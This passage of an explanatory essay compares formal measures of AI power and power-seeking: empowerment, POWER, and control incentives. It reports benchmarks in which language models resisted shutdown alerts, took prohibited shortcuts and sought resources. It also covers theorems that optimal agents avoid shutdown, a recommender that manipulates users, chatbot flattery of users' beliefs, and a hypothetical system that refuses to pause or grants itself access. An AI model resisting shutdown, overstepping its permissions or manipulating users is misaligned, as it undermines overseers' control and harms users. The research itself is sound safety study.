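where *A* is the agent's sequence of actions, *O* is what it observes straight afterwards and *p*(*a*) is a way of choosing the actions at random. *I* is the mutual information, which here is the number of bits that someone would learn about the actions by seeing the result. One bit answers one yes-or-no question. If the first system picks one of the eight valve settings at random, the valves then reveal its choice, and it takes three yes-or-no answers to specify one setting out of eight. Its empowerment is 3 bits. The valves look the same whatever the second system does, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

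Unreliable controls reduce empowerment. If a system can set only one valve, and the valve ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

The empowerment calculation uses the effects of actions the agent could take, whether or not it ever takes them. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes empowerment as the "maximal potential causal flow" from an agent's actuators to its sensors. The random choice of actions that achieves this maximum is only a device for the calculation. According to *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, even an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't choose its actions that way.

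Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power instead as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models where the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a score. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

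$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state, *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent could expect from that state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and 𝔼 averages over possible goals.

Suppose that each valve setting has a score drawn at random between 0 and 1. The first system can choose the best of the eight settings, which scores 8/9 on average, so its POWER is about 0.89. The second can't change the present setting, which scores 0.5 on average, so its POWER is 0.5. An agent that can change nothing still has POWER above zero because the world may happen to suit it.

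In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues study whether a system with a given goal would have a use for its control over a particular variable. They draw the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes stand for the system's decision and its utility.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to get clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a political post makes a reader angry and an apolitical post leaves her calm. An angry reader clicks on political posts 5 times a week and a calm reader clicks on them twice, while both click on apolitical posts 3 times. The system does best by recommending political posts, which get 5 clicks. If the reader saw political posts but stayed as calm as apolitical posts would have left her, she would click only twice, so the system gains by changing her opinions.

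In general, a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is a decision *d* for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

*U* is the system's utility when it follows the policy. *U*<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> is its utility if *X* alone takes the value it would have had under *d*. In the example, the two sides are 2 and 5.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. To remove the path, designers could reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions. Political posts would then earn 2 and apolitical posts 3, and the system would gain nothing by making her angry. It might still change her opinions as a side effect. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and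 whoever draws them has to know the causal structure first.

### Who chooses what counts?

We can calculate all three measures from a causal model, as we can with performative power. But each also requires a choice that the model doesn't contain:

| Measure | First system | Second system | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 0 bits | Which results count, and after how many steps |
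| POWER | 0.89 | 0.5 | The probability of each goal, and the discount |
| Control incentive on the valves | Only if its goal depends on them | None | The system's goal |

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that an agent need not care about its entire future state, so a "sensor" picks out the parts that count. If the engineer's sensor registers only valve 1, the first system's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1, though the system can do exactly what it could before. Empowerment also depends on the number of steps, and in one of Turner and colleagues' examples it keeps changing according to whether that number is odd or even. POWER avoids that problem but depends on the goals considered. If the only goal is to leave the valves as they are, both systems have a POWER of 1.

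A cost-of-living index is similar. Its prices are facts, but someone has to decide how much weight to give bread and petrol. The engineer could not learn how to weight the valves from any experiment on the plant, although once she has chosen the weights, the rest of the measure is causal.

A measure of causal effect can be useless for its purpose if it counts the wrong effects. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways an AI assistant could set up a person's controls. In the first, she can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps, but the switches affect nothing she cares about. She has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, so her empowerment is 9 bits. In the second, the switches don't work, but she can reach whichever of four goals she has, and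 her empowerment is only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would choose the first setup over the one that lets her reach her goal.

Heitzig and Potham had proposed a measure that takes account of goals in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Without discounting, a person's power is

$$\log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where *C*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that she would reach goal *g* if she pursued it, and ζ is a number greater than 1. Someone who is certain to reach any of the four goals has a power of 2 bits. With the useless switches, she can reach none of them, and her power is minus infinity.

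This measure gives the sensible answer about the switches, but the analyst still has to choose the goals and ζ. Suppose one arrangement gives a person an even chance of reaching whichever of four goals she pursues, and another makes her certain of reaching one goal and unable to reach the others. If ζ is 1.5, her power is 0.5 bits in the first arrangement and 0 in the second. If ζ is 3, it is −1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the ranking reverses. We can't decide which ranking to prefer from the probabilities alone, because that depends on how much she should value a wide choice compared with a reliable one.

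### Do most goals favour seeking power?

Turner and colleagues are best known for theorems about what agents would do if they acted perfectly. Suppose an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or go to any of seven other states and stay there. Assign eight different rewards to these eight states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the largest reward in one-eighth of the orders. In the other seven-eighths, the agent must avoid shutdown to get the highest average reward.

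The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes that an agent could reach. If one set contains a copy of the other after states are relabelled, and neither set overlaps with the agent's remaining options, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as the smaller one. Since an agent can do only one thing after shutdown and usually has many options before it, the theorem often implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

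The theorems assume a finite Markov decision process and an agent that acts optimally. "Most" refers to a count of rearranged rewards, which may not match how likely developers are to choose them. A developer who deliberately rewards a system for accepting shutdown has picked from the one-eighth. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but think that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They also note that trained systems rarely act optimally, and that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

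Even under these assumptions, the action that gives an agent more POWER is not always the best one. In one of their examples, one road leads directly to two possible final states. Another leads to a place from which the agent can reach a third final state, or the same two by a longer route. The second road gives the agent more POWER, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But if the three states are equally likely to be the best, the first road is the right choice two-thirds of the time.

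Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that we can predict much from it, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That seems right, because an agent that could bring about almost anything would have less need to give up one kind of control to gain another.

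### Does a power index predict behaviour?

March's test was whether an index of power helps predict what happens. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, found that estimates of empowerment correlated strongly with language-model agents' average task performance. The correlation doesn't show that empowerment predicts harm, or that it predicts better than the causal model it summarises. Two benchmarks from 2026 are more relevant to harm because they measure whether language models tend to seek power.

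Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, count an AI system as seeking power if it gathers resources, avoids supervision or resists being shut down when its task doesn't require this. Turner and colleagues instead define an action as seeking more power than an alternative if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. A system that obtains administrator rights because it needs them to install a program might be seeking power under Turner and colleagues' definition, but not under the one in *SysAdmin*.

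In one experiment, seven models administered a simulated Linux computer. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases seem to have been mistakes, because it could see a list of later tasks and took this as permission to start them. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 cases that the judge did not flag, and assumed that the judge was right about the rest.

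Azarm and colleagues' power-seeking rate excludes refusals to stop, which they recorded separately. They sometimes sent a security alert, with the correct code, that told the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, usually on the grounds that someone was trying to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. The models may have had some reason to be suspicious, because the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages. But anyone who wants to know whether an operator can stop the system would learn more from the refusal rate than from the power-seeking rate.

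Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, changed the circumstances one at a time to see what affected behaviour. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that policy usually prohibited. In one task, a team was running out of money for its cloud services. The model could request more money or take credits from another team without the required approval. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%.

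When the shortcut was prohibited and the official procedure worked, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 trials. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When policy permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points.

A forecaster who knew only the overall rate would expect shortcuts in about 5% of trials, while one who also knew whether the official procedure worked would expect 2% or 18%. Knowing which model is acting also helps, because the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 17% of trials and the other eight in 2.2%. But three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of cases, so a single score for each model would still be a poor predictor of how often it takes shortcuts on a particular task.

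This gives March some support, although the tasks were short simulations and the study can't establish why the models behaved as they did. Both benchmarks also measure a system's tendencies, but power is an ability, so a system that rarely seeks power may still control every valve in the plant.

### When people lose power gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, government and other social systems little by little, even without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile AI system. Such a loss would be hard to assess by studying one effect at a time.

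Suppose any one of ten departments in a ministry can halt a bad decision, and the ministry hands the departments over to AI systems one by one. After nine handovers people can still halt any bad decision, so none of the nine has changed what the ministry can be made to do. The tenth removes the last human check. If we compare each handover with the situation just before it, we blame the tenth alone for the loss of human control.

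A defender of causal measures can reply by considering several changes together. The ten handovers jointly remove human control, and the number of departments that could halt a decision falls from ten to zero. These are ordinary causal facts. Measuring empowerment would not have revealed the danger earlier, because people as a group can still either halt a decision or let it through until the tenth handover, so their empowerment stays at 1 bit until then and drops to 0 afterwards. To notice the danger in time, the ministry has to count the remaining checks, and a general interest in power might lead somebody to do so.

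A measure of power isn't enough to predict whether institutions will keep handing over control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A forecaster has to defend this assumption and explain why the handover would continue.

Some evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate was much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Disempowerment potential became more common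 over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it.

The word "potential" matters, because a transcript doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A user who sends her partner a message the chatbot wrote might have written much the same thing herself. We could restate the worry as a claim about effects, that her wishes had no influence on the message because it would have been the same if they had been different. But she may still be able to ignore the chatbot and write her own message, in which case she has stopped using her power without losing it. To find out whether she has lost it, researchers would have to see how well she manages without the chatbot.

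### Could an AI system aim to increase human power?

Heitzig and Potham suggest that AI systems might be safer if they made decisions by managing human power instead of maximising some other reward. Such a system has to compare options that help the same person in different ways, so it needs weights for the effects as well as a list of them.

Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. But they say it might also manipulate people's beliefs, redistribute power between people and sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it. In their model, it does these things only when doing so increases total human power, so Heitzig and Potham aren't sure whether to call this behaviour undesirable. Their evidence comes from analysing simple situations and from an experiment in a small grid world, and they say the approach needs tests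 in large environments with real people.

The refusal to pause is a good reason not to rely on the total, because gains elsewhere can hide the loss of a person's ability to stop the system. If people want to be able to pause a system under all circumstances, its designers can state that as a separate requirement. The requirement is about a specific effect, that the system stops if a person presses the button.

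### Which jobs need a measure of power?

A causal model of the situation usually predicts better than an index. The shortcut experiments suggest asking what the system is trying to do, whether the permitted route works and what other routes are open to it. Indices can also rank the same situations differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked 50 situations in each of 1,000 randomly generated environments by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with human power. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, even though they had left out cases like the useless switches.

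Evaluators who test a system before deployment have a stronger reason to study power, since they don't know what people will later ask it to do. They should test what it can bring about under many different instructions, including harmful ones. They also need to distinguish what it could do in principle from what it knows how to do. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some choice of ticket would win, but nobody would say this gives a player the power to win. They suggest calculating POWER from the best strategies the agent knows about, which means a system can gain power simply by learning.

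After deployment, developers could use logs to monitor how much power users have kept. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using how often users get what they wanted, and how often they would by chance, to calculate a minimum for how much outcomes reveal about users' goals. If there are four possible goals, and users succeed 90% of the time when chance would give 25%, the minimum is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. But the minimum would be 0.42 bits if users always got one of the three goals they didn't want, so the success rate itself is more informative.

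Incident investigators mostly need to know actual causes. If gas escapes from the plant, they want to know who opened the valve. They may also ask who could have shut it, because a system's inaction could be a cause of the leak only if the system could have shut that valve at that time. This is true of the first system but not the second. A score of 3 bits doesn't help, since it doesn't identify the valve or the time.

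The case for a concept of power is strongest when someone has to write rules about what a system may be *able* to do. Computer administrators already follow the principle of least privilege, giving each user or program only the permissions its work requires. A rule that denies a system access to a plant's gas valves protects the plant whatever the system's goal is, and inspectors can check it before anything goes wrong. A rule against releasing gas is also worth having, but it leaves the system able to do so.

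Such a rule should name particular abilities, such as spending money, changing permissions or disabling a shutdown button, because a 2-bit limit on empowerment would forbid the eight-coloured lamp and allow the hospital switch. The rule also has to cover abilities a system can acquire. Suppose the second system, which can read the gauges but not control the valves, can edit the list of who may control them. Its empowerment over the valves is 0 bits after one step but 3 bits after two, because it can first give itself access and then choose any of the eight settings.
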